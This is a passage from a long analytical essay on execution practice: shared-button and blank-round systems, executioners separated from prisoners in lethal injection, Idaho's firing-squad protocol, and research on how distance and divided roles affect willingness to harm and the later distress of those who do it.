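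South Carolina's experience suggests that secrecy about the shooters can make it harder to establish what happened, even when every rifle is live. In April 2025 three people fired at Mikal Mahdi, but the autopsy found only two wounds in his chest. The state said that two bullets had gone in at the same place. Mahdi's lawyers disputed this and said that the shooters had largely missed his heart. The shooters were best placed to say where they had aimed, but they were anonymous.

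Unplanned records may also reveal who fired the live rounds. In *Army executes Nidal Hasan by firing squad*, Slayton (2026) cites news reports that soldiers present at Fort Hood filmed the execution from several angles. A clear enough film might show which rifles kicked, undoing the anonymity that the army's nine blanks were meant to provide.

### Who answers for a dead button?

The argument for holding everyone answerable is that the three officers in Tokyo all know what the buttons are for and all press them at the same moment so that a man will hang. The one with the live button differs from the others only because of wiring that he did not choose and knows nothing about. Philosophers call this kind of accident moral luck. If such luck makes no difference to what people have to answer for, then either all three are answerable for the death or none is. It is hard to believe that none is,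 since they carried out the hanging together.

Even if two of the officers caused nothing, they may still have acted wrongly. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made any difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong.

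This fits a squad with four live rifles very well, but it fits the dead button less well, because pressing it adds nothing to the force that opens the trap. But pressing it does help to hide which officer caused the death. If the prison has three buttons because officers would find a single one unbearable, the two officers who press dead buttons help to make the hanging possible. They resemble the men at Halifax who stretched out an arm towards the rope without touching it, except that those men wanted their neighbours to see.

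People who defend the practice as care for staff can accept all of this and reply that the state hides only which employee worked the trap, not who is answerable for the death. Arab News reported that in 2010 Japan's justice minister, Keiko Chiba, signed the orders for two hangings although she opposed capital punishment, and attended both. Her role was public knowledge. The officers had not chosen the sentence, and they may have looked after the prisoner for years. An employer who gives people such a task should protect them as far as it can, and the public gains very little from learning which button was live.

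The defenders also have a point, because feelings do not always follow arguments about blame. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel something that a bystander would not, and would think less of him if he didn't, though we may also try to comfort him. An officer who has carried out a lawful order may be in a similar position. Not letting him know that he killed the prisoner can be a kindness, even if he is no less responsible than the others.

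This seems a fair defence of keeping quiet about the wiring, but a weaker defence of the whole design, because an officer who decides at the last moment that the hanging is wrong has only one chance in three of stopping it. A prison could instead protect its staff by letting them decline beforehand without penalty and relying on volunteers, as the army did at Fort Hood. The risk is that nobody will volunteer, as happened to Cowing.

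## What is lost when the executioner works from another room?

A prison can also protect its staff by putting a wall between them and the prisoner. In American states that use lethal injection, the people who inject the drugs generally work in another room or behind a screen, several yards from the person they are killing. Oklahoma adopted lethal injection in 1977, and it became the country's main method of execution. *Lethal injection in the modern era* (2024), a study by the anti-death-penalty group Reprieve, counts 1,407 lethal injections carried out or attempted by the end of 2023. Outside war, no other arrangement for killing at a distance has been used for so long.

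### Behind the wall

Human Rights Watch's *Lethal Injection Procedures*, part of an April 2006 report, describes the usual layout. Officers strap the prisoner to a gurney and somebody inserts a line into a vein, in some states behind a closed curtain. Both steps have to be done at the prisoner's side. Witnesses then see the prisoner through a window, alone in the chamber and attached to a line that runs to where the executioners are. The warden gives a signal and the executioners start the injection. In some states, they can see into the chamber through a one-way mirror.

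The executioners trigger the execution from one place while other people watch from another. The warden or a more senior official has the power to stop it, and may depend on both groups to tell him that something is wrong.

During an operation, an anaesthetist stays beside the patient, checks that the patient is unconscious before the surgeon starts, and keeps checking. Human Rights Watch knew of no state that required anyone to do the same for a prisoner being executed.

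Doctors are the people best qualified to do this work, but the American Medical Association's code of ethics tells them not to take part in executions. They may not insert a line or monitor the prisoner's vital signs, though they may certify the death once someone else has declared it. The association cannot take away a doctor's licence, but since 2010 anaesthetists who take part have risked losing their certification from the American Board of Anesthesiology. Some doctors help anyway, and in Missouri a surgeon seems to have placed the lines.

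Elsewhere, states relied on paramedics, technicians and their own officers. Human Rights Watch found that twelve states' protocols did not mention the executioners' qualifications, and that eight more referred only to "training", "competency" or similar general terms. The warden responsible for Louisiana's team said he had "no clue" whether its members were trained to give anaesthesia through a vein. Florida advertised for its executioner in local newspapers and paid $150 for each execution.

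### How a failure goes unseen

If the line slips out of the vein, the drugs collect in the surrounding flesh. An executioner behind a wall cannot see the swelling, so he empties the syringe and goes on to the next. The prisoner is supposed to be unconscious by then, but he may not be, and he may be unable to tell anyone, because the sequence that most states used for decades included a paralysing drug. A warden looking into the chamber sees him lying still, as expected.

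A witness who notices something odd is behind glass and has no authority to interrupt. A staff member who notices has to understand what it means and then tell an official who can stop the execution. The official then has to get the order to the executioners, who may have finished by then.

A better view of the prisoner would not be enough to tell whether he is unconscious. North Carolina's warden testified that he could tell when prisoners were unconscious because they snored, as all of them had in 24 executions, and he had no other test. In Pennsylvania the staff placed the prisoner's head near the executioners' window so they could see whether he looked asleep. According to Peter Sebel, an expert on measuring anaesthesia, neither snoring nor appearing to be asleep is an adequate sign.

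The prisoner is the person most likely to notice trouble, while he can still talk. At San Quentin in December 2005, Stanley "Tookie" Williams asked, "You guys doing that right?" when a sweating technician spent eleven minutes looking for a vein in his arm.

### Two anaesthetists for Michael Morales

Two months later a federal judge tried to put a qualified observer back in the room. California was about to execute Michael Morales for murder, and his lawyers argued that he might be awake and in extreme pain without anyone knowing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Morales v. Hickman*, Judge Jeremy Fogel gave the state a choice between changing the method to avoid this danger and having a medically qualified person independently verify that Morales was unconscious.

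The state found two anaesthetists willing to attend. They withdrew on the night of the execution, after learning that the appeals court expected them to step in if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. Apparently they had been willing to watch but not to intervene. The judge then let the state use the other method, provided that a licensed professional gave the injection inside the chamber, directly into the prisoner's intravenous line. The prison could not comply and called off the execution, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *California lethal injection litigation timeline and factsheet*. California had found people to inject a prisoner from the next room, but it could not find a licensed professional, at least at such short notice, who would do it standing beside him.

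Fogel visited the execution chamber and heard four days of evidence. On 15 December 2006 he concluded that California's procedure created "an undue and unnecessary risk" of cruel and unusual punishment (quoted in JURIST, *Federal judge rules California lethal injection protocol ‘intolerable’ under constitution*, 2006). His ruling in *Morales v. Tilton* (Fogel, 2006) listed five defects. One was the execution site, a converted gas chamber with a cramped room next to it. The light was poor, and the team stood too far away to tell whether a prisoner was conscious. The other four were the selection of executioners, their training and supervision, the prison's record-keeping and the team's preparation of the drugs.

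Moving the executioners to the prisoner's side would not have fixed those other four defects. But distance made them more dangerous, because a badly trained team that can see the prisoner has some chance of noticing its own mistake.

The Death Penalty Information Center's *A closer look at the ruling on lethal injections in California* points out that the ruling was provisional and concerned California's protocol "as actually administered in practice". The ruling did not condemn lethal injection itself. The governor agreed to revise the procedure, and the prison built a new chamber. California has not executed anyone since January 2006.

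### The case for the wall

Prison officials had not publicly explained why no trained person stayed beside the prisoner, so Human Rights Watch guessed at their reasons. Officials might have wanted to keep the executioners anonymous, though surgical caps and masks would do that, or to spare staff from standing next to someone they were killing. Human Rights Watch agreed that this would be hard to bear, thought it should be, and said prisons should not expose prisoners to pain "simply to spare the feelings of the executioners".

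A better defence is that the wall only has to separate the prisoner from the executioners, so somebody else can stay and watch. Kentucky's protocol, which the US Supreme Court upheld in *Baze v. Rees* in 2008, worked like this. The executioners were in a control room, but the warden and deputy warden remained in the chamber, where they could watch for problems with the intravenous line. The state's medical experts had testified that swelling would make a leak very obvious, even to an ordinary person.

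Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, had testified for the prisoners when that case came to trial in 2005. *Death Bed* (Denno, 2006), her essay about the trial, also describes her earlier study of the protocols of 36 states. She blamed many of the method's problems on vague laws, ill-informed staff and protocols that were sketchy and, where they did give detail, often contained striking errors. Denno opposed the method and was a witness for one side, but Human Rights Watch's findings from the states' own documents support her account. If she was right, a warden in the chamber is not much of a safeguard unless someone has taught him what to look for and what to do when he sees it.

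### Clayton Lockett

During Clayton Lockett's execution in Oklahoma on 29 April 2014, several people were in the chamber with him, but they still took too long to find out what was wrong.

The staff spent 51 minutes looking for a vein before they settled on one in Lockett's groin, according to a timeline by the state's prisons director, Robert Patton, in GBH's *Oklahoma issues timeline of botched execution* (2014). Reprieve puts the number of punctures at 16. Somebody then laid a sheet over his groin for the sake of his dignity, which hid the place where the line went in from the people standing near him. The executioners could not have seen it anyway, because they were on the other side of a wall.

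The drugs were not reaching the vein properly. Lockett writhed, clenched his teeth and strained to raise his head. When the staff lifted the sheet, they found a swelling larger than a golf ball. Kentucky's experts had been right that an ordinary person would notice such a swelling, but only if they looked under the sheet.

Officials lowered the blinds sixteen minutes into the execution and led the journalists out, according to UPI (2014). According to Patton's timeline, he then asked the doctor whether Lockett had received enough of the drugs to kill him, and the doctor said no. Patton asked whether there was another vein and whether enough drugs were left, and the doctor again said no. Patton halted the execution, and Lockett died minutes later. Officials first said that he seemed to have had a heart attack, which Reprieve repeats, but an autopsy ordered by the governor found that the drugs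 had killed him.

By the time someone who could stop the execution knew what was wrong, stopping it achieved very little. Pressing the right lever on Woodbridge's gallows in Connecticut would have left the prisoner alive, but Lockett already had part of a lethal injection in his body, and the staff had no plan for what to do next. IRE's *Questions remain about botched Oklahoma execution* (2014), which summarises an investigation by the *Tulsa World*, says that officials had only "technically halted" it. They had no back-up drugs to restart it, and Oklahoma's policy contained few fail-safes, if any.

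Patton asked for an outside inquiry because he thought people would find it more credible than one by his own inspector general. The governor, Mary Fallin, gave the job to the Department of Public Safety, which was separate from the prison service but still part of the state government. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Oklahoma's own investigation points to only minor problems in botched execution* summarises the investigators' report from that September. They found that the main cause was the badly inserted line, but also found too little training, no plan for emergencies, and communication problems between the people inside the chamber and those outside it.

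Investigators also found that officials had "substantially complied" with the protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigators issue report on Oklahoma execution*. That finding does less to clear the officials than it seems to, because the protocol had no instructions for emergencies and so was easy to follow during one.

Even the people in the chamber disagreed about what happened late in the execution. Four told investigators that Lockett had not moved, one said he had moved slightly, and a sixth remembered more forceful movement. The journalists could have helped settle this, but the blinds were down.

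Michael Thompson, who led the inquiry, said that better training would have prevented the problems and that Oklahoma had carried out 110 executions without a problem before this one (News On 6, 2014). He may have been right about the training. But if an execution can go wrong while the prisoner is paralysed and the executioners cannot see him, some of the 110 may also have gone wrong without anyone noticing. The record would be much better evidence if someone competent had been checking.

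### Failures that had nothing to do with the wall

Reprieve classed 73 of the 1,407 executions as botched, or about 1 in 19. An execution counted if it had at least one of seven kinds of problem, such as repeated attempts to insert a line, signs of consciousness after the injection, or a halt partway through. Reprieve's researchers started from existing lists of botched executions, including its own and one by Michael Radelet, the historian of Colorado's hangings. They think the true number is much higher because states keep so much secret. The figures cannot show how often distance was to blame, because the seven categories don't cover where the staff stood.

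In several of the longest cases, distance was certainly not the main problem. When Alabama executed Joe Nathan James in 2022, officials spent about three hours trying to insert intravenous lines. Alabama called off Doyle Hamm's execution in 2018 after two and a half hours, and Ohio called off Romell Broom's in 2009 after about two. The staff inserting the needles were right beside these men and could see that their attempts were failing, but they kept trying. Being close did not make them stop, or at least not soon.

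Oklahoma made a different kind of mistake with Charles Warner, whom it had planned to execute on the same night as Lockett. A state grand jury later recorded that the prison department rewrote its protocol in September 2014. In January 2015, the department executed Warner with a wrong drug. Someone standing beside him throughout could have missed the error, because it was on a label.

The executioner's distance matters most for a failure like Lockett's leaking line, which can hardly be seen except from the prisoner's side. Distance can also cause leaks. According to Human Rights Watch, a line long enough to reach the executioners needs several extensions and connectors, and each one adds to the risk.

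Reprieve's most troubling result is that states botched 8% of executions of Black prisoners (37 of 465) and 4% of executions of white prisoners (28 of 780). The wall between executioner and prisoner does not seem to explain the difference, since Black and white prisoners in the same state generally die in the same chamber, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

### Idaho looks for a button

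On 28 February 2024, Idaho's executioners tried at least eight times to insert an IV line into Thomas Creech in front of witnesses, and gave up after 58 minutes. That October, the prison department moved the insertion of lines to a preparation room, out of the witnesses' direct view, according to *Petition for Judicial Review of Agency Action* (Owens and Horwitz, 2026), a court filing by lawyers for Creech and another condemned man, Gerald Pizzuto.

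News organisations sued for a better view of lethal injections in Idaho, and in 2025 a federal judge barred executions there until the media could see and hear more of them, according to East Idaho News' *Judge blocks Idaho executions until prison officials improve media access*. The state appealed, and the case was still before the appeals court in May 2026.

In March 2025, Governor Brad Little signed a law making the firing squad Idaho's primary execution method from July 2026. Shooting avoids the difficulty of finding a vein but requires people to fire the guns. When Little signed an earlier firing-squad bill in 2023, he said that the state must carry out justice while "minimizing stress on corrections personnel".

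In the Idaho Statesman's *Idaho plans for firing squad executions aim to keep prison staff from rifles* (2025), a spokesman for the state's prison department said that it preferred a remote-operated system, which would allow executions "with minimal involvement from our staff". Bruce Skaug, the legislator who sponsored the firing squad law, was less keen, calling the system "one more thing that could go awry if the button doesn't work". He understood that riflemen would be standing by in case it failed. States had given up Leuchter's injection machine over similar fears of malfunction.

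Firing a remote rifle at a prisoner who has shifted in the chair would be a worse failure than the rifle not firing. A person behind the rifle can see the movement and correct his aim or wait. An operator in another room could do so only with a clear view, a means of moving the rifle and permission to hold fire. A failure with remote rifles would at least be easier to notice than a leaking intravenous line, because everyone present would know the rifles had fired and a doctor could examine the wound.

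Idaho never had to solve these problems. Fixler reported in May 2026, in *Idaho eyes restart of death row executions as firing squad draws near*, that the department had failed to get a push-button system and would use a "manual process" while it continued to look at remote options. The chamber was ready in June, at a cost of more than $1.2 million, but without the remote control Randall had described earlier in the year.

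The protocol that the department's director, Bree Derrick, approved on 8 June relies on police officers instead. Fixler reports in *Idaho to rely on law enforcement volunteers for firing squad executions* that the team has six law enforcement volunteers: three shooters, two alternates, and a leader who loads the rifles and gives the order to fire. Only two officials may know their names. Idaho hides the shooters' identities from the public, but all three rifles hold live rounds, so none of the shooters can believe they fired a blank. After the volley, the leader of the medical team watches a heart monitor, and the director can order a second volley.

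After Idaho failed to put the trigger in another room, it gave the job of shooting to officers who work elsewhere and have probably never guarded the prisoner. Derrick had said in 2025 that such officers were "psychologically equipped" for the task, but Bryan Lovell, who leads the state's Fraternal Order of Police, doubts it. He told Fixler that officers train to use deadly force to protect themselves or others, and that an execution is at "the complete opposite end of the spectrum".

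Volunteers for Idaho's firing squad can back out at any time, according to KIVI's *Idaho details how firing squad executions will work under new state policy*. Tokyo's three-button system does not give officers this protection. The Idaho rule does not protect the prisoner, however, because an alternate can replace a shooter who leaves.

Creech and Pizzuto sued in a state court in Ada County on 6 July, five days after the law took effect, though some local coverage called it a federal lawsuit. A law from earlier in 2026 exempts execution "procedures" from the state's rules on administrative decisions, so they argue that requirements for choosing and training the team are not procedures. They also argue that Derrick approved those requirements in secret without giving reasons. Kentucky's highest court held in 2009 that administrative rules of this kind apply to executions, but Ohio's held in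 2021 that they do not.

The prisoners object that the volunteer shooters must hit a target of the right size but do not have to show that they can adjust if it moves or shoot accurately alongside others. They also object that nobody screens the volunteers for how they might react to killing a person. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Idaho death sentenced prisoners challenge arbitrary and capricious firing squad protocol* (2026) notes that Idaho's rules let witnesses hear a lethal injection as well as see it, but the firing-squad policy has no such provision, even though sound has helped reporters document executions that went wrong.

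Opponents put up a billboard in Boise that July with the message "Idaho, Don't Shoot Tom Creech". By early December 2026 there were no reports of a ruling in the lawsuit, a new death warrant or an execution.

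## Do distance and shared tasks make killing easier, and do they spare those who do it?

Idaho's prison department wanted remote-controlled rifles so that its staff would be involved as little as possible in the shooting. Officials who favour such designs usually hope that people will be more willing to kill from further away, or when each does only part of the work, and that they will suffer less afterwards. A design could make people more willing to kill without reducing their suffering, since an officer might press a button without hesitating and then sleep badly for years.

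Researchers also have to study the two in different ways. Psychologists can test willingness in a laboratory, using something much milder than killing. To learn about the aftermath, they have to ask people who have taken part in real deaths.

### Milgram's wall

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told each volunteer, the "teacher", to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every mistake, and to move up one switch each time, towards a maximum of 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

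Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, put together the results of 21 of them, covering 740 people. Five versions, with forty volunteers each, bear most closely on distance and shared tasks:

| Version | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
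| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

Hearing the learner made almost no difference, but fewer volunteers went to the end when he was in the room with them, and fewer still when they had to hold his hand down. The last drop was only four people and could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the overall trend is stronger. When Haslam and colleagues analysed the 21 versions together, closeness to the learner was one of eight factors that affected how many people continued.

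In the version with the highest figure, almost all the volunteers were willing to read out the questions while a second "teacher", who worked for Milgram, pressed the switches. They may have felt less responsible for shocks they did not give, but they also had less power to prevent them. An ordinary teacher ended the shocks by stopping, whereas here the other man could presumably have carried on alone. Tokyo's three buttons also have both effects. Milgram ran only one version of this kind, so we cannot tell from his results which effect mattered more.

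Moving the experimenter away made volunteers less likely to obey, the opposite of moving the learner away. When he left them to continue alone, with a telephone number where they could reach him, 9 of 40 went to 450 volts. When he left recorded instructions, 15 did. In an American execution chamber, the wall separates the executioners from the prisoner, but they are usually beside their colleagues and waiting for the warden's signal. Going by Milgram's results, people are especially likely to carry on when the victim is far away and the authority is near.

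However, separation by a wall did not make the teachers want to hurt the learner. When teachers in the next room could choose the shock level themselves, only one in forty went to the maximum.

Psychologists still disagree about why so many volunteers obeyed. Milgram thought they had entered an "agentic state", in which a person carries out somebody else's wishes without feeling fully responsible. Others think the volunteers identified with the scientific purpose, or feared a confrontation with the experimenter. In the versions where volunteers could stop without confronting the experimenter, about 11% on average went to the end, compared with about 55% in the others. Researchers working in Milgram's archive have found that his staff did not always follow the procedure he published.

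Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend Milgram's explanation and report a milder version of his experiment that stopped at 150 volts. Half of their 80 volunteers taught the learner the material before testing him. Nine of those 40 refused to go to the end, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. That difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the teachers on more often, and this second difference was statistically significant. If the effect is real, Idaho's police volunteers should be more willing to fire than prison officers who have looked after the condemned man for years.

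### Ladybirds by video link

Milgram's volunteers had an experimenter pressing them to continue. In an experiment published in 2017, Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues at California State University, Northridge, removed most of that pressure and used insects as the victims. They gave each student ten ladybirds in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. The students had to kill two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill the rest if they liked. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died.

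Some students sat two feet from the machine and others operated it over a video link. Those in the room killed fewer ladybirds, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, which reports 317 students. The university's own account, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), reports more than 330. Both say it made little difference whether the remote students believed the machine was nearby or across the country. Rutchick and his colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than distance in miles. If the same were true of killing people, an executioner in the next room might be almost as detached as a drone pilot on another continent.

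Students who killed more ladybirds reported fewer negative feelings about it. Killing may have become easier with repetition, or the students who minded least may have killed the most.

There seems to be no direct replication. The nearest recent work, *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2026), used interactive videos of the footbridge dilemma, a thought experiment in which pushing one man off a bridge would save several others. Large differences in the victim's apparent distance affected people's choices, but small ones did not. This is roughly compatible with Rutchick's result, although participants knew that nobody in the videos would actually die.

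People might find it hard to kill at close range because they have to watch somebody suffer or because the movement itself repels them. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate these explanations by asking people how much they disliked seeing others in pain and how much they disliked harmless but unpleasant actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. In four experiments, dislike of the actions better predicted how strongly people condemned harming someone in a moral dilemma. In a fifth, the unpleasantness of the action and the expected suffering both had large effects.

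These were judgements about imaginary cases. But if the same two kinds of reluctance hold people back from real killing, some machines will weaken one and some the other. With the guillotine, the executioner no longer had to swing an axe, but he still stood beside the prisoner. In a lethal injection chamber, a wall also hides much of what happens to the body from the executioner.

### A twentieth of a second

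Sharing a killing might also make it easier by weakening each person's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. People asked about this directly may give the answer that makes them look best, so researchers often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay. People give shorter estimates when they press the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moves their finger, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

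In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this measure to study how the sense of agency changes when one person gives another an order. In their first experiment, 36 women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give the victim a painful shock, earning five cents each time she did, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and ordered the agent to carry out the decision, and both earned the money.

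The agents' estimates averaged 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed, so obeying seems to have weakened their sense of agency. The commanders showed no matching gain. Their estimates averaged 477 milliseconds when they gave the orders and 475 when they only watched, so by this measure they felt no more agency over the shock when they ordered it than when they watched.

The commanders accepted afterwards that they were responsible, whatever their estimates of time suggested. On average, they rated their responsibility at 81.5%, not significantly below the 89% that agents gave themselves when they had chosen freely. Agents who had obeyed orders put theirs at 41%. The commanders also chose slightly more shocks than they did as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29.

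Critics doubt that intentional binding measures agency. Marc Buehner, a psychologist at Cardiff University, reported in 2012 that people also perceive a shortened interval when a machine presses the button, if they see the press as the cause of what follows. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what participants saw and felt, and found binding of the same size whether or not anyone had acted intentionally. On this view, the effect shows that the brain has linked a cause to its result, but not necessarily that the person feels they were the cause.

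This criticism weakens some of the 2018 comparisons more than others. An agent feels her own finger press the key and a commander does not, which could explain why free agents gave shorter estimates than commanders. That difference less easily explains the gap between free and obedient agents, because both pressed the same key and heard the same tone. But obeying differs from choosing in other ways, such as having to listen for an instruction, and these might affect a person's sense of time.

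Long practice in following orders may also matter. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, gave a similar task to civilians and people in the Belgian armed forces. Civilians had a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed than when they chose freely. Junior cadets and privates showed no such difference, apparently because their sense of agency was already weak when they chose freely. Senior cadets, who had trained as officers, resembled the civilians. Officer training may have restored their sense of agency, since the researchers found no sign that cadets with a weaker one had dropped out before becoming senior cadets. But the researchers did not follow the same cadets through that training.

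In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants either decided whether a victim should receive a shock or passed on the experimenter's decision. Another person pressed the final button, except in some rounds with commanders, when a simple robot did. Participants watched the victim's hand on video while lying in a brain scanner. Activity in brain regions that respond to other people's pain was equally low in commanders and intermediaries, and lower than in people who had given the shocks themselves in an earlier study with a matching design.

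The direct agents came from that earlier study, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 40 participants from the scanner analysis because those participants had given too few shocks to produce a reliable signal. They were probably among the most reluctant, so the scanner results describe people who were comparatively willing to hurt someone for money.

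A second study measured electrical activity at the scalp. Participants' sense of agency was about the same whether they were commanders or intermediaries, and whether a human or the robot carried out the order. But one brain response to the victim's pain was stronger when the robot carried out the order. Giving the last step to a machine may have made commanders more alert to the pain, perhaps because no other person shared the responsibility. The robot pressed whichever button it was told to press, so the result is weak evidence about software that helps to choose a target.

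These experiments were very different from killing. The victims in the later studies had agreed to receive the shocks, which were mild, and in the 2018 study everybody took a turn as the victim. People may be much more reluctant when a life is at stake, but prisons and armies have far more time and authority than experimenters to overcome that reluctance. It is reasonable to conclude that distance and a smaller role can make people readier to do harm under orders, but nobody can calculate from these results how many more prison officers would agree to carry out an execution from the next room.

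### "I wasn't the executioner"

People who kill as part of their job have to explain it to themselves. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people switch off self-condemnation for the harm they do. His *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* sets out eight of them. People can justify an act by its purpose, give it a milder name or compare it with something worse. They can say that somebody else ordered it or that many people shared in it. They can also play down the suffering, treat the victim as less than human or blame the victim.

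Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared moral disengagement among three groups of penitentiary staff in three Southern states, namely the teams that carried out executions, the support teams that comforted the families of the victim and the prisoner, and guards who had no part in executions. The execution teams were the most inclined to justify the killing, disown responsibility and dehumanise the prisoner. The uninvolved guards rejected these ways of thinking, and the support teams rejected them more firmly.

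The study cannot establish whether killing prisoners taught the execution teams to think this way. People who already thought this way might have been more likely to volunteer, or wardens might have preferred them. Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which makes it more likely that the work itself has an effect. Even so, colleagues who found the work intolerable may have left, and hearing relatives describe brutal murders may also have made support staff more disengaged.

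It also cannot show that moral disengagement protected anyone. Some executioners said the job got easier with time, but one was troubled that the two or three executions after his first had not upset him as the first had. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said.

The teams divided their work even when no machine required it. One officer strapped down the left leg, another the right leg, and others the arms, torso and head. A guard at San Quentin who had strapped prisoners' legs to the death chair at 126 executions said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner." He knew exactly what he had contributed each time, unlike an officer in Tokyo's button room. He could disown the killing because he thought of it as a single act that somebody else performed.

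Michael Osofsky, who led the 2005 study, began interviewing death-row staff at Louisiana's Angola prison as a teenager. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* describes his conversations with 50 of them, from guards to the technicians who inserted the intravenous lines. They called themselves "soldiers of the court" and took pride in treating prisoners as people, which is hard to reconcile with the dehumanisation he and his colleagues later found in execution teams. One execution team member told the later researchers, "By not knowing them, you can do your job." The Angola interviews included officers who talked to the condemned men every day, which may partly explain the difference.

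Many of the Angola staff were anxious about their part in killing, and some worried about their own salvation. One officer never slept on the night after an execution. Others said they stopped thinking about executions when they left the prison gates, but Osofsky suspected they were suppressing their feelings. He put the divorce rate among the execution team at about 75%, compared with 50% nationally. The comparison is weak because the prison was remote, many staff lived on its grounds, and guarding prisoners is itself stressful. It would have been fairer to compare the team with Angola officers who took no part in executions.

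### What an officer in Tokyo wanted instead

The Japanese officer who said that hanging "haunts our dreams for years to come" also said in *The Pressure of Death Row* that he wanted Japan to change to lethal injection. He explained that hanging gives the officer the impression of having killed somebody "with his own hands". He evidently did not think the three buttons removed that impression. It is doubtful whether injection would either, since the officer in Louisiana who could not sleep worked at a prison that used it.

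He was one man speaking for his colleagues. If he had only done other jobs at hangings, his nightmares would not show that the buttons failed to help the three people who press them. The buttons might also help those three, but not enough.

No trial has compared executioners who know they killed with executioners who do not. Firing squads offer a natural comparison, because all of South Carolina's shooters fire live rounds while one of Utah's fires a blank. But there have been very few recent executions by shooting, and the states keep the shooters' names secret. Each state also selects its own volunteers, so any difference between the squads might come from the shooters themselves rather than the blank. Prisons have used sets of triggers in which only one is live for more than a century, without good evidence that they work.

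### Counting the damage among drone crews

Armies and air forces have collected much more information about drone operators. Most of it concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition in which people relive a traumatic experience, avoid reminders of it and remain on edge. The results vary a good deal.

In an anonymous survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone crew members, 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*). Medical records had put the figure below 1%, so estimates can differ several-fold within one air force depending on how researchers count cases. Crew members may hide symptoms from a doctor who could take them off duty, while some people who report symptoms in a survey would not be diagnosed after an interview.

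About half the crews responded to the survey, but only 27% of those in special operations did. If special operations crews carried out more strikes than others, the survey may have missed many of the people with the most to report. For comparison, surveys of troops returning from deployment have found PTSD rates of 10 to 18%, and about 3.5% of American adults have PTSD in any given year.

Crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week, or had spent more than two years in the post, were more likely to meet the criteria, so some of their distress may have come from exhaustion. But a later survey by many of the same researchers suggests that what they saw also mattered. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 6.15% of the 715 crew members surveyed met the criteria, and that those involved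 in more events that killed bystanders were at greater risk. One reason for the higher figure may be that the survey covered only crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened.

US Army records are more reassuring. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) covers 678,548 enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the 2,856 drone operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After the researchers adjusted for age, previous deployments and other differences, the operators' risk was still about a third lower.

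Killing through a screen may still be no less harmful than killing face to face. The army's operators use drones for surveillance as well as attack, so many of them may never have killed anyone, and many of the soldiers in the comparison group hadn't either. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the army may have selected more resilient people for the job, or that operators may have played down their symptoms to keep it. The researchers followed people for only about two and a half years on average, too short a time to detect problems that develop later.

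Israeli operators seemed healthier still. In *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) found no clinical PTSD among the 41 they studied. Operators with more than three years in the job had more symptoms of depression and stress than newer ones, though on average they remained below the level for a diagnosis. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the Israeli air force screens its operators strictly. Gal and colleagues also cite a study with a contrasting result, in which drone operators from the war in Afghanistan were at greater risk of PTSD than soldiers who had fought there directly.

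Rates of PTSD may also miss some of the harm. Someone who feels guilty about a killing may have moral injury, which is distress at having done or allowed something that violates their own moral beliefs, without having the symptoms of PTSD. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, says that operators who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than those who only watch, even if their rates of PTSD are similar. The distinction is plausible, but the review should be read with caution. For instance, it gives the rate of PTSD in the American army study as 8.2%, when the study itself reports 3.26%.

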